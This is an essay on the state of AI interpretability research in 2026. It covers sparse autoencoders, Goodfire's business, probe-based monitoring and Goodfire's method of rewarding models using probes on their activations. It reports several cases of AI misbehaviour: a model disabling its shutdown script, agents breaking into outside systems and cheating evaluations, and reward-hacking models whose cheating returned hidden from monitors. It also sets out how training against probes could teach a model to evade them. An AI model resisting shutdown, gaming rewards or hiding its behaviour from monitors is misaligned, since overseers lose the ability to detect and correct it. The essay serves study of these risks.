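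Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a test but miss every lie the model tells without writing this first. Google DeepMind's team also criticises one of its favourite examples, the game in which auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. The auditors received training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some of them could succeed with little more than a clever text search. The team recommends continuing to check whether a task still reflects the goal, which is sensible but depends on the same judgement that failed before.

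The rule on methods is to try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering before building anything complicated. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the team read its reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They solved the problem by telling the model clearly that shutdown took priority, without having to examine its activations. When Anthropic researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well as anything from a sparse autoencoder.

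The team still sees a use for sparse autoencoders under this rule. It considers them powerful for discovering the unexpected, but recommends that researchers who already know what they want to study collect examples of it. It also mentions a study in which autoencoders did better at spotting personal information, though not on English-only data. The company released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, which suggests the team still saw some value in the method.

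The team said that it had a lot of freedom and didn't need to prove itself useful to Google, though a company might be expected to prefer research with quick uses. Outsiders can't easily verify the team's account, but the negative results are a reason for the change that doesn't depend on Google's interests, and people outside AI companies had made similar arguments earlier. One long-time critic of the field replied to the announcement that the disappointment had been foreseeable, and blamed a culture of revering star researchers. That culture may explain part of the concentration on one method, but its influence would be hard to separate from that of the early results, which looked good at the time.

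### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's research on sparse autoencoders, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not the company. He compared using simple methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. A programmer can do this for hours and still misunderstand the bug, while a proper debugger quickly exposes several false assumptions at once.

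Gao's other main argument is that if researchers don't know why a safety measure works, they can't tell when it will stop working on future systems. Understanding the mechanism could at least give them a warning, and might still apply to models built quite differently from today's.

He also disputed that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanations predict, or disable everything outside a supposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests. A 2022 circuit for one simple grammatical task involved more than two dozen attention heads, while OpenAI's newer work explains tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen much smaller parts.

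This comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because OpenAI trained new models with few connections to make them easy to understand, whereas the researchers of 2022 analyzed an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and thinks the approach could be extended to ordinary models. He also accepts that it can't itself scale to the most capable ones, and hopes instead for a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, that would offer lessons for the next step.

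A commenter doubted that complete understanding was possible even in principle. A model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could keep in mind. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't help much, because one would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If the goal is reduced to explaining particular behaviours well, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic goal. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the ambitious view, although it doesn't much weaken Gao's argument for deeper explanations.

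Another commenter thought that pragmatic methods could ultimately achieve less than a deeper understanding of models. Once developers act on a signal from inside a model, they may push the model towards hiding it. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, though nobody in the discussion offered evidence of how much harder.

A commenter replying to Google DeepMind raised the broadest objection, arguing that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Researchers who consider only work they expect to be useful within ten years would miss such ideas.

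The team had already partly conceded the point. It agreed that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and that some people should do it, and said its members disagreed about how many. But it expected too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it. Someone else replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because a list of great discoveries leaves out the people whose curiosity led nowhere.

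Induction heads fit the objection fairly well, since nobody studying them in 2021 could have planned for H3. But they are an awkward example for safety researchers, because the unexpected use was in building more capable models. Another participant made a similar point about AI as a whole, saying that curiosity drove much of the progress that now worries people.

Sparse autoencoders provide limited evidence for either side of this dispute. Their results were disappointing, but they were a large, coordinated bet on a particular solution, with agreed measures of success, so their failures don't count against open-ended curiosity. The results better support comparing a method with simple alternatives early, which curious and pragmatic researchers can do equally easily. Google DeepMind asks exploratory projects to make this comparison after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and lets them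 continue if they show promise.

Several groups still aim for deeper explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, describes its search for mechanistic explanations of neural networks as an ambitious bet. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It credits the pragmatic approach with grounding its work in real behaviour, but finds something missing in both the pragmatic and the ambitious approaches.

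### Methods in late 2026

No method is now as central to the field as sparse autoencoders were in 2024. Linear probes and steering vectors are the methods to beat for detecting or changing a property that researchers can name in advance. They need little compute, and they looked better in the 2025 comparisons than many people had expected.

Researchers often use transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. It does this by predicting the layer's output from its input through a small number of active latents. Versions that span several layers make it easier to follow a calculation through the model. Gao considers this line of work less rigorous than OpenAI's but easier to apply to the most capable models. Google DeepMind found that transcoders share many of the strengths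 and weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

A growing number of methods translate activations directly into ordinary language. In one, researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, cites the limits of sparse autoencoders as a reason to move toward such methods. Neuronpedia's page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* now links to "Natural Language Autoencoders", marked as new. These methods are easier to use than a dictionary of millions of latents, but a fluent answer can be as wrong as Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers, so researchers need to check it against the model's internals.

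In their November survey, Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including pragmatic interpretability, ambitious interpretability, studying how features form during training, and having AI systems do the interpreting. This field is more varied than the one Smith and colleagues thought was over-invested in a single tool. Whether interpretability as a whole attracts too many people and too much money is a separate dispute. According to a contested claim from October 2026, researchers had misread superposition, so even the starting point is no longer secure.

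## Goodfire and the money behind interpretability

Investors backed interpretability despite disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In April 2025 Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, raised $50 million to build a business on mechanistic interpretability. Its announcement listed sparse autoencoders among the advances its researchers had pioneered. Within 19 months OpenAI had talked about buying the company for more than $5 billion.

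### From a seed round to an offer from OpenAI

Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Ho, the chief executive, and Balsam, the chief technology officer, came from a recruiting start-up that Ho had founded and where Balsam had been the first engineer. McGrath had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is to advance people's understanding of advanced AI systems.

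| Date | Event | Amount | Lead investor or bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed round | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Series B, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | $150 million | B Capital |
| Summer 2026 | Acquisition talks, no deal | Over $5 billion | OpenAI |

The three rounds add up to $207 million. What the company promised in return changed from one round to the next.

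In 2024, Goodfire offered a debugging tool that would let developers find the cause of a fault inside a model and correct it without expensive retraining. The announcement cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour, so the expected customers were ordinary companies with unreliable chatbots.

By 2025 Goodfire's pitch also covered science and work with the developers of the most capable models, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Anthropic was among the investors, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, but it reportedly put in only $1 million, or 2% of the round, so the endorsement was probably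 worth more to Goodfire than the money.

The 2026 announcement went further and proposed a new way to build models. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline understates the amount, lists "rethink training" among the uses of the money. Yan-David Erlich, a partner at B Capital, explained the investment by citing his time helping to run Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking machine learning experiments. He had watched thousands of teams record what their models did without being able to find out why. By this reasoning, a tool that explained why models behave as they do could sell to everyone who already pays for tracking software.

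The new investors included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He also co-founded Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funded the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, some of whom worked at Goodfire. This overlap isn't improper, but it shows how few people fund the field. The announcement does not name Anthropic among the investors in this round.

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its security incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI staff were trying to work out why the company's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. The same outlet's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* added that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick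 Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. ITHome's Chinese summary of the main report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, says that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

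### What the company sells

Goodfire's early platform, Ember, let users inspect and steer the features inside a model. Its successor, Silico, automates more of the research. A user states a goal, such as finding out why a model invents citations. Silico then plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results the user can inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. Its tools include probes, sparse autoencoders, tests of cause and effect, and methods for tracing a behaviour to training data.

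Silico began as an internal tool. It costs business customers $1,000 per user per month, while a custom project staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost over a million dollars, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The automated version is meant for people without the specialists' experience. Barez and colleagues have doubts about such tools in automated audits, so customers still have reason to check what Silico's agents report.

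The scientific work rests on a different idea, that a model trained on biological data may have picked up regularities no biologist has noticed, and that a researcher who can read its features might recover them. Goodfire has done this kind of work on Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, and on other genetic models with the Mayo Clinic. The Mayo collaboration produced EVEE, a free resource that gives predictions and possible mechanisms for 4.2 million genetic variants. Goodfire's most ambitious claim is that it found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's by examining a model built by the start-up Prima Mente. It calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

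That is the company's own description in a funding announcement. A biomarker earns money only if it identifies patients better or more cheaply than existing tests, and showing that usually takes years of clinical work. Feedback is quicker in materials science, although someone still has to make the proposed materials. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that a model given signals from its own internals proposed about 30% more usable candidate materials with the desired properties.

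### Monitoring with probes

Monitoring is the product closest to the field's safety goals and the easiest to explain to a customer. Many companies already use a second language model, often called an LLM judge, to check the first model's output. The judge has to process everything the first model writes, whereas a probe adds very little cost because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

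Goodfire tried this with the Japanese technology company Rakuten, whose AI agents handle customer messages. Those messages may contain personal data, so a developer would prefer to train the detector on artificial ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that, after training on artificial data, probes built on sparse autoencoders worked much better on real data than other probes did. The autoencoder probes performed about as well as LLM judges and cost far less. This is a useful exception to the negative results on autoencoders, though it covers a single task.

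In September 2026 Goodfire turned to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend, such as finding the answer key. Its post *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it while the model is working. The post opens with the attack on Hugging Face that July, which made it a good time to sell such a detector. In that attack, hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to learn how to cheat on an evaluation.

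The title goes beyond what a probe can establish. Cheating runs might differ from honest ones in other ways, for example by opening unusual files, and the probe might be detecting those differences instead.

A buyer also needs to know how rare the behaviour is. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs with a probe that catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones (invented figures, not Goodfire's).

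| Share of runs that cheat | Cheats caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The same probe is excellent in a training environment where models cheat all the time and a nuisance in a product where they hardly ever do. One remedy is to send only the flagged runs to an LLM judge. If the probe costs p per run, the judge costs j, and the probe flags a share f of runs, then:

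average cost = p + f × j

Suppose the judge costs 1 unit per run and the probe costs 0.01. In the middle row the probe flags 1.89% of runs, so if the judge reads only those, the average cost is 0.01 + 0.0189, or about 0.029 units per run. This is about 35 times cheaper than using the judge on every run, and the judge can dismiss most of the false alarms. But the judge never checks the 100 cheating runs that the probe missed.

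Google set up a similar system without Goodfire. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and finds that pairing them with a prompted language model gives the best accuracy while using little compute. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Probes have commercial value, but two of the richest possible customers can build them in-house, and a linear probe takes minutes to train once someone has the right examples. Goodfire would have to sell them something harder to copy, perhaps the examples or skill at predicting where a probe will fail.

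### Where the returns must come from

After the February round, some AI safety researchers doubted that Goodfire could make the more than a billion dollars of future profit needed to justify its valuation without selling to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. They therefore expected Goodfire to help those developers use model internals in training, whatever it intended at the time. This worried them because a developer that trains a model against an interpretability tool may no longer be able to use that tool as an independent check on the model.

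Some arithmetic helps explain the suspicion. If investors value a maturing software company at ten times its yearly revenue, a convenient round number rather than a rule, Goodfire would need $125 million a year to support a $1.25 billion valuation. At $12,000 per user per year, it would need about 10,400 Silico users, probably many times the number of full-time interpretability researchers. Alternatively, it would need 125 customers at once for custom projects at $1 million each. At OpenAI's price of $5 billion, it would need roughly 41,700 users or 500 projects. Very few organisations can pay a million dollars for a study of a model, and frontier developers are the obvious ones.

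Defenders of the company saw other markets. If interpretability could reliably extract discoveries from scientific models, drug companies would pay a great deal for it. Businesses that run open-weight models or train their own usually have no interpretability team, so they need outside help more than Google does. One sympathetic researcher thought the critics were giving investors too much credit, because venture capitalists sometimes back an exciting subject without a detailed plan for making money, and Golden Gate Claude had impressed a lot of them.

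The two sides disagreed about how easily a frontier developer could use such a service. Defenders expected developers to resist strongly, because training runs are delicate and expensive, and nobody wants to add an unusual component without a large benefit. A critic replied that a competent engineer could add a probe to the later stages of training within days. If the critic is right, developers could do this with little technical difficulty and would pay an outside company little to help.

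Goodfire was fairly open about its intentions. In its 2025 announcement, it promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers", and in its February 2026 announcement it described methods for retraining a model by acting on selected parts of its internals. One of these methods had reportedly halved a language model's hallucinations. Three weeks later, Goodfire published a post on collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. This does not necessarily mean it was working with a frontier developer, since some open-weight models are also that large. In early November, the company presented a training technique that it had tested only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

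In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. It had reportedly refused to be bought because it hoped to sell to several frontier developers, so the critics seem to have been right about its likely customers. They have not yet been shown right about how those customers would use its work, because monitoring a training run does not change the model's internals, whereas rewarding the model for what a probe detects does. But the same engineers, platform and access would work for both, and the stated aims include improving alignment as well as observing it.

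OpenAI presented the arrangement as one of four independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, although the company will also publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says this looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, with "deep access" left undefined.

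Goodfire's commercial ties could influence its assessment of OpenAI or make the assessment easier to dismiss. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire a few months earlier and could be a large customer, so Goodfire would have to consider future sales if it found something embarrassing. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has held a small stake in Goodfire since 2025, which OpenAI could point to if Goodfire published a harsh report. These ties don't make the technical work worse, but an engineer hired to debug a training run can do a fine job and still be the wrong person to tell the public whether the run was safe.

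### Other sources of money

AI developers fund much of the field from their own budgets and rarely publish the sums. The computing power used for Gemma Scope gives some idea of the scale. A developer's own team has advantages that grants can't provide, such as access to the newest closed models and colleagues who can put a finding into a product the same month. The developer also decides which findings the team can share outside the company.

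Philanthropies offer smaller sums with more freedom to publish. In February 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Goodfire alone raised almost four times as much in February 2026. The call for proposals covered 21 research areas, only a few of them in interpretability, and grants could fund anything from a single project's expenses to a new institute.

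Governments have mostly supported interpretability as part of broader research programmes. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, started in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, including interpretability among many other subjects. It offered computing power and grants of up to £1 million. Ordinary science funding also matters, as it did for H3.

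These funders want different things from the same researchers. A philanthropy can consider a careful negative result money well spent, while a venture fund needs a product that customers will buy within several years. Developers' teams fall in between, and Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on autoencoders. A start-up seems less likely to publish negative results about the main feature of its platform.

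### Does interpretability take too many people?

Some critics argue that this money funds the wrong work. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that most accounts of how interpretability would reduce the danger from AI were weak and did not justify the attention the subject received. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are complex systems that nobody can usefully explain by starting with their smallest parts. They wanted researchers to start with patterns across the whole network.

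The charge often comes with a social explanation, which is that interpretability appeals to both newcomers and AI companies. It gives newcomers beautiful pictures, quick experiments and papers that conferences accept. It suits companies because they can work on understanding their models better without building fewer of them or slowing down. Goodfire, for example, can sell the same service as a safety measure and as a way to improve the product, so it can raise $150 million more easily than a researcher whose main proposal is that a company delay a release.

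Barez and colleagues also count lost opportunities among the field's risks, in a survey meant to explain and promote the field. Six of them list the start-up Martian as an affiliation, so the criticism comes from insiders. One experienced interpretability researcher was blunter in 2026, conceding while defending Goodfire's line of research that nobody had yet shown that model internals were useful for anything important in safety, apart from probes that detect misuse.

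Whether the field has too many people depends on what the next person would add, which is easy to confuse with what the field has achieved so far. Suppose the value of a field with n researchers is:

value = a × ln(n)

Here a is the field's importance, and the logarithm means that each extra researcher adds a little less than the one before, about a / n. If 200 people work on interpretability and 50 on some neglected safeguard (invented numbers again), interpretability would have to be four times as important before a newcomer should choose it. So someone can believe that interpretability is the most valuable safety research and still advise students to work on something else.

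Defenders can answer that real fields do not follow such a smooth curve. Interpretability is young, and if it needs many shared tools and trained people before it produces useful results, the two-hundredth researcher may contribute more than the fiftieth. They can also point to probes, which were an academic curiosity for years and now run in Gemini. On this view, the poor record of 2023 to 2025 is evidence against one method but little evidence against the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own preference partly supports this reply, because linear probes and steering vectors work with patterns across many activations. Google DeepMind's pragmatic researchers had moved in the same direction, so by the end of 2025 part of the disagreement was about which work should be called mechanistic interpretability.

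The formula also assumes that people and money can move freely to the neglected safeguard, and mostly they can't. Goodfire's investors were choosing among technology companies, so if they had turned it down, they would probably have backed another AI start-up rather than a study of how to slow AI down. The $207 million therefore took little or nothing from other safety research. Hiring may have taken more, because skilled people are scarce and a well-funded company can outbid a university or a non-profit. Goodfire recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Harvard and Stanford, and started a fellowship for newcomers in October 2025. Some of these people would otherwise have made models more capable, so safety research lost nothing when they joined. Others might have worked on the safeguards that Segerie thought were short of people.

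## Using interpretability to train models

Goodfire's critics expected the company to end up helping developers use model internals in training. In February 2026, Goodfire announced this as a goal and called it "intentional design". The same month, it published a first demonstration, which used probes on a language model's activations to reward the model for stating fewer falsehoods. The training was inexpensive and the model improved, but the demonstration restarted an argument about whether anyone should work on such training.

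### Intentional design

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, compares this to an open-loop control system, which acts without measuring its own effects, like a heater on a timer. He wants training to work more like a thermostat, with researchers seeing what the model is about to learn from each training example and keeping only the lessons they want.

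McGrath's example is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. After training on many such texts, the model is better at maths and always talks like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire runs a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and gives each feature a score:

score of feature k = average over all tokens of f(k) × (d(k) · g)

Here f(k) is how strongly the feature is active at a token, d(k) is its direction, and g is the gradient, which shows how changing the activations would change the loss. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose arithmetic lies along (1, 0), pirate speech lies along (0, 1), both features are active at strength 1, and the gradient at the only token is (−2, −3). Arithmetic then scores −2 and pirate speech scores −3. Training moves against the gradient, so this example would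 strengthen both features, pirate speech more than arithmetic. A language model could then read the features' labels and decide which changes to keep, guided by an instruction such as "stop talking like a pirate".

Keeping only the wanted lesson is harder than finding it. According to McGrath, the obvious method of deleting the pirate part of the gradient, which leaves (−2, 0), fails because the data still favour pirate speech and the model learns it through some other component, such as a later layer. He calls such attempts "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. Goodfire says some algorithms can keep only the wanted lesson, but the essay does not describe them.

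In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, McGrath gives inoculation prompting as an example of a method that works with the training process. Suppose a training environment has loopholes that let a model score well without doing the task. If the instructions do not permit using them, a model that exploits one learns that ignoring instructions is rewarded. Inoculation prompting tells the model that loopholes are fine, so it can exploit one without learning to disobey. The weakness is that the same prompt applies to every example, including those unrelated to loopholes. Intentional design is supposed to respond to each example separately.

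### Probes as a source of reward

Goodfire's first demonstration is more modest than the essay because it changes the source of the reward in reinforcement learning rather than dissecting gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A program can quickly score a maths answer or a piece of code, but checking a biography takes a person or a language model that searches the web, and both are too slow and expensive to use millions of times.

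Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes to imitate the expensive check. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards. It relies on earlier evidence that a model's activations can contain information about whether a statement is true even when the model writes a false one. This is plausible because people ask language models for fiction as well as facts, and a model that can write both needs some way to represent the difference.

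The team used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google chat model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers, searched the web, and found 23% of the claims unsupported. Gemma then got a chance to correct or withdraw each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the attempts. With these labels, the team trained four probes:

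1. The localisation probe finds the words that make up a factual claim.
2. The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. At 0.7 or above, the model has to reconsider the claim.
3. The correction probe estimates the probability that a proposed correction fixes the error.
4. The retraction probe does the same for an attempt to withdraw the claim.

In one published example, the model wrote that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business. The Commission did block a merger of the two companies, but in 2019. A good correction would have given the right year, but the model wrote that it was not aware of a blocked deal in 2005 and advised the user to check the source. Gemini counted this as a retraction.

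Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the team made them worth less:

reward for a correction = p
reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ)

Here p is the relevant probe's estimate, and λ rises when retractions exceed 40% of attempts and falls when they are below 40%. With p at 0.8 and λ at 0.1, a correction earns 0.8 and a retraction 0.455. The correction reward is kept between 0.1 and 0.95, and equivalent limits apply to retractions. Standing by the claim earns nothing. The original Gemma also screens every attempt, and gibberish loses points while vague wording earns none. Training then compares 32 attempts at the same claim and favours those that score above the group's average.

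The most important design choice is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma rather than on the model being trained. The copy processes the text that the trained model has written, and the probes score the copy's activations. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations unless the text it writes also changes.

### What the training achieved

After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 new questions and reported 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced. That figure is for the whole system, with the probes attached and the model choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The averages over three training runs show where the reduction comes from.

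| Setting | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model writing without interruption | 15.8 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after subtracting resolved errors and adding false alarms | 7.4 |

The model's changed behavior accounts for 10 points of the reduction, which is all that someone running the trained model without the probes would get. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections into the unfinished answer, which stops the model from building on the error and also seems to make it write more carefully afterwards. The remaining 12.5 points are the direct effect of fixing or withdrawing individual claims.

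The baselines make the contribution of the training clearer.

| Method | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma, probes attached, corrections inserted | about 31% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the correction and retraction data, same set-up | 39.4% |
| Gemma trained with feature rewards, corrections recorded but not inserted | 31% |
| Gemma trained with feature rewards, corrections inserted, best of 32 | 58% |

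Attaching the probes to Gemma and interrupting it when they flagged a claim achieved more than half of the headline figure without any training of Gemma. Training with feature rewards added about 27 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data added only about 8, though the team evaluated just one such run.

The comparison with Gemma's own written judgement is probably the best evidence that the activations were useful. For each flagged claim, the team drew 256 attempts from the original model and picked one, either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade them from 1 to 10. The probes' choices resolved about 34% of the correctly flagged errors, and Gemma's choices resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a model on the model's own written grades, and it hallucinated more than before.

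All these measurements come from the company that developed the method and hopes to sell services based on it. Gemini labelled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic mistake in its fact-checking could have affected both. The researchers checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand to guard against this.

They also checked whether the training had harmed the model in other ways. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed (the largest drop was two points, on a test of general knowledge), and uninterrupted answers contained as many factual claims as before, so the model had not simply learned to say less. But the paper gives little attention to one side effect in its detailed results. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it 37% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This is because a readable, specific correction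 earned a reward of at least 0.1 even if the probe rated it as worthless, while standing by a true claim earned zero. The harm was limited, since there was only about one false alarm per answer and the 58% already accounts for it. In about 3% of answers, though, a mistaken intervention derailed the rest of the answer. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model first discussed it and then kept interrupting itself to say that it had never heard of it.

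Goodfire reports a large saving from using probes, but its figures leave out the cost of the labels behind them. *Features as Rewards* puts the cost of computing rewards over the first 300 training steps at $3,818, against $344,064 for Gemini with web search. An accompanying blog post puts all 360 steps at roughly $2,500, and neither text explains why this is lower than the paper's figure. To produce the labels, Gemini checked every claim twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 interventions. At the search price used in the paper, that comes to about $58,000. Including the labels reduces the cost advantage for a single training run from about ninety times to roughly six, although a developer could reuse the probes for further runs.

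### Why a training signal may stop being a test

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed using interpretability as a held-out check, meaning a test the model is never trained to pass. Developers would train a model by other means and then examine its internals to find out whether the training had worked. If they have already used the internals in training, a good result may only show that the model learned to pass that test.

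The standard warning comes from an OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. Cheating fell at first, then returned without the plans appearing in the reasoning, so the researchers could no longer detect it by reading the reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, named this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", and critics of Goodfire use the same name for training on activations.

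Suppose a toy model has two activations, and a detector flags an answer as a lie if the first activation is above 2. If a developer trains the model until the detector flags nothing, at least four different changes could have produced that result.

| State of the model | Activations during a lie | Activations during a true answer | Does the old detector flag lies? | Could a new probe find them? |
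|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| It stops lying | None | (0, 1) | No lies to flag | No lies to find |
| The first activation falls by 3 | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | No | Yes, with a lower threshold |
| The second activation now marks lies | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | No | Yes, in another direction |
| The difference disappears | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | No | No |

The developer wanted the model to stop lying but can't use the old detector to check whether it did, because the detector gives the same reading after all four changes. A new probe could expose two of the three failures, but training it requires new, correctly labelled examples. To label them, the developer needs another way to know when the model has lied.

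Such a way exists for hallucinations, because Gemini can search the web, but it may not exist for a model that conceals its intentions. The objection is therefore much stronger for deception than for factual errors, and Goodfire's founders largely accept this. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Daniel Balsam said he would not currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive. McGrath said that nobody should yet use them in training a frontier model. He would first want serious tests showing that people could still audit the model's internals at least as well as before.

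### Goodfire's replies

McGrath calls the crudest version of this approach, backpropagating through a probe on the model being trained, an "extremely bad idea". The gradient then pushes the model's activations in exactly the direction that evades the probe. Goodfire's design prevents this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. In the toy example, a lie would still produce (4, 1) in the copy, however much training had changed the model's own activations.

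The trained model could still write text that the copy misjudges, such as an invented correction phrased like a true one. To check for this, the team compared the probes' scores with the results of Gemini's web searches, which were not used directly in the reward. McGrath finds it implausible that the model could have learned both to fool the probes and to anticipate what a stronger model would find online, and for this task his argument is convincing. He also said that when training went on too long, the model became incoherent before the probes stopped working, so the team stopped training at that point. A more capable model might stay coherent for longer and have more time to find phrases that fool the probes.

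Goodfire also reports that the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which suggests that its representations had hardly moved, though this might have happened anyway. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for who had written a text before and after several models' ordinary post-training, which didn't train against the probes. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell by at most 0.15 standard deviations. Goodfire's result shows that the rewards didn't obviously damage these probes, but it doesn't show that the method would protect them against a stronger incentive to hide something.

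Goodfire also replies that developers can use different tools for training and testing. Training tools run on every example, so they need to use little compute, and a developer might choose sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A developer needs to examine a finished model thoroughly only once, and could use slower methods, such as language models trained to answer questions about activations, or automated agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath admits that if all the tools depend on the same assumption about how models store information, they could all fail on a model that violates it. He also calls all such solutions hypothetical for now.

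### Nanda's case for doing the research

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended this research more broadly. He pointed out that all training optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, developers reward answers that people like, even though they know people sometimes like wrong answers. By current convention, it is acceptable to train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning. Nanda saw no fundamental reason to forbid training on internals while allowing training on behaviour. He thought that whether to allow it depended on facts that nobody yet knew.

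Critics replied that a developer who trains only on behaviour can still look for trouble in the model's written reasoning, and then in its activations, but one who trains on the activations too has nothing further to examine. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many things, and that training against a simple probe might ruin that probe but leave more complex probes working, along with methods that translate activations into words. One participant added that reward models, which developers have long used to score answers, often amount to a probe on a language model's last layer, and that this had not done interpretability serious harm.

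Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different situations. Nanda was defending research on small models, where researchers can learn from a failure without anyone being harmed. The critics were thinking about what companies would do with a technique that seemed to work. One critic expected developers to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and thought developers should instead have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thought outsiders could easily test whether a method hides bad behaviour, and would have liked one of his students to do it.

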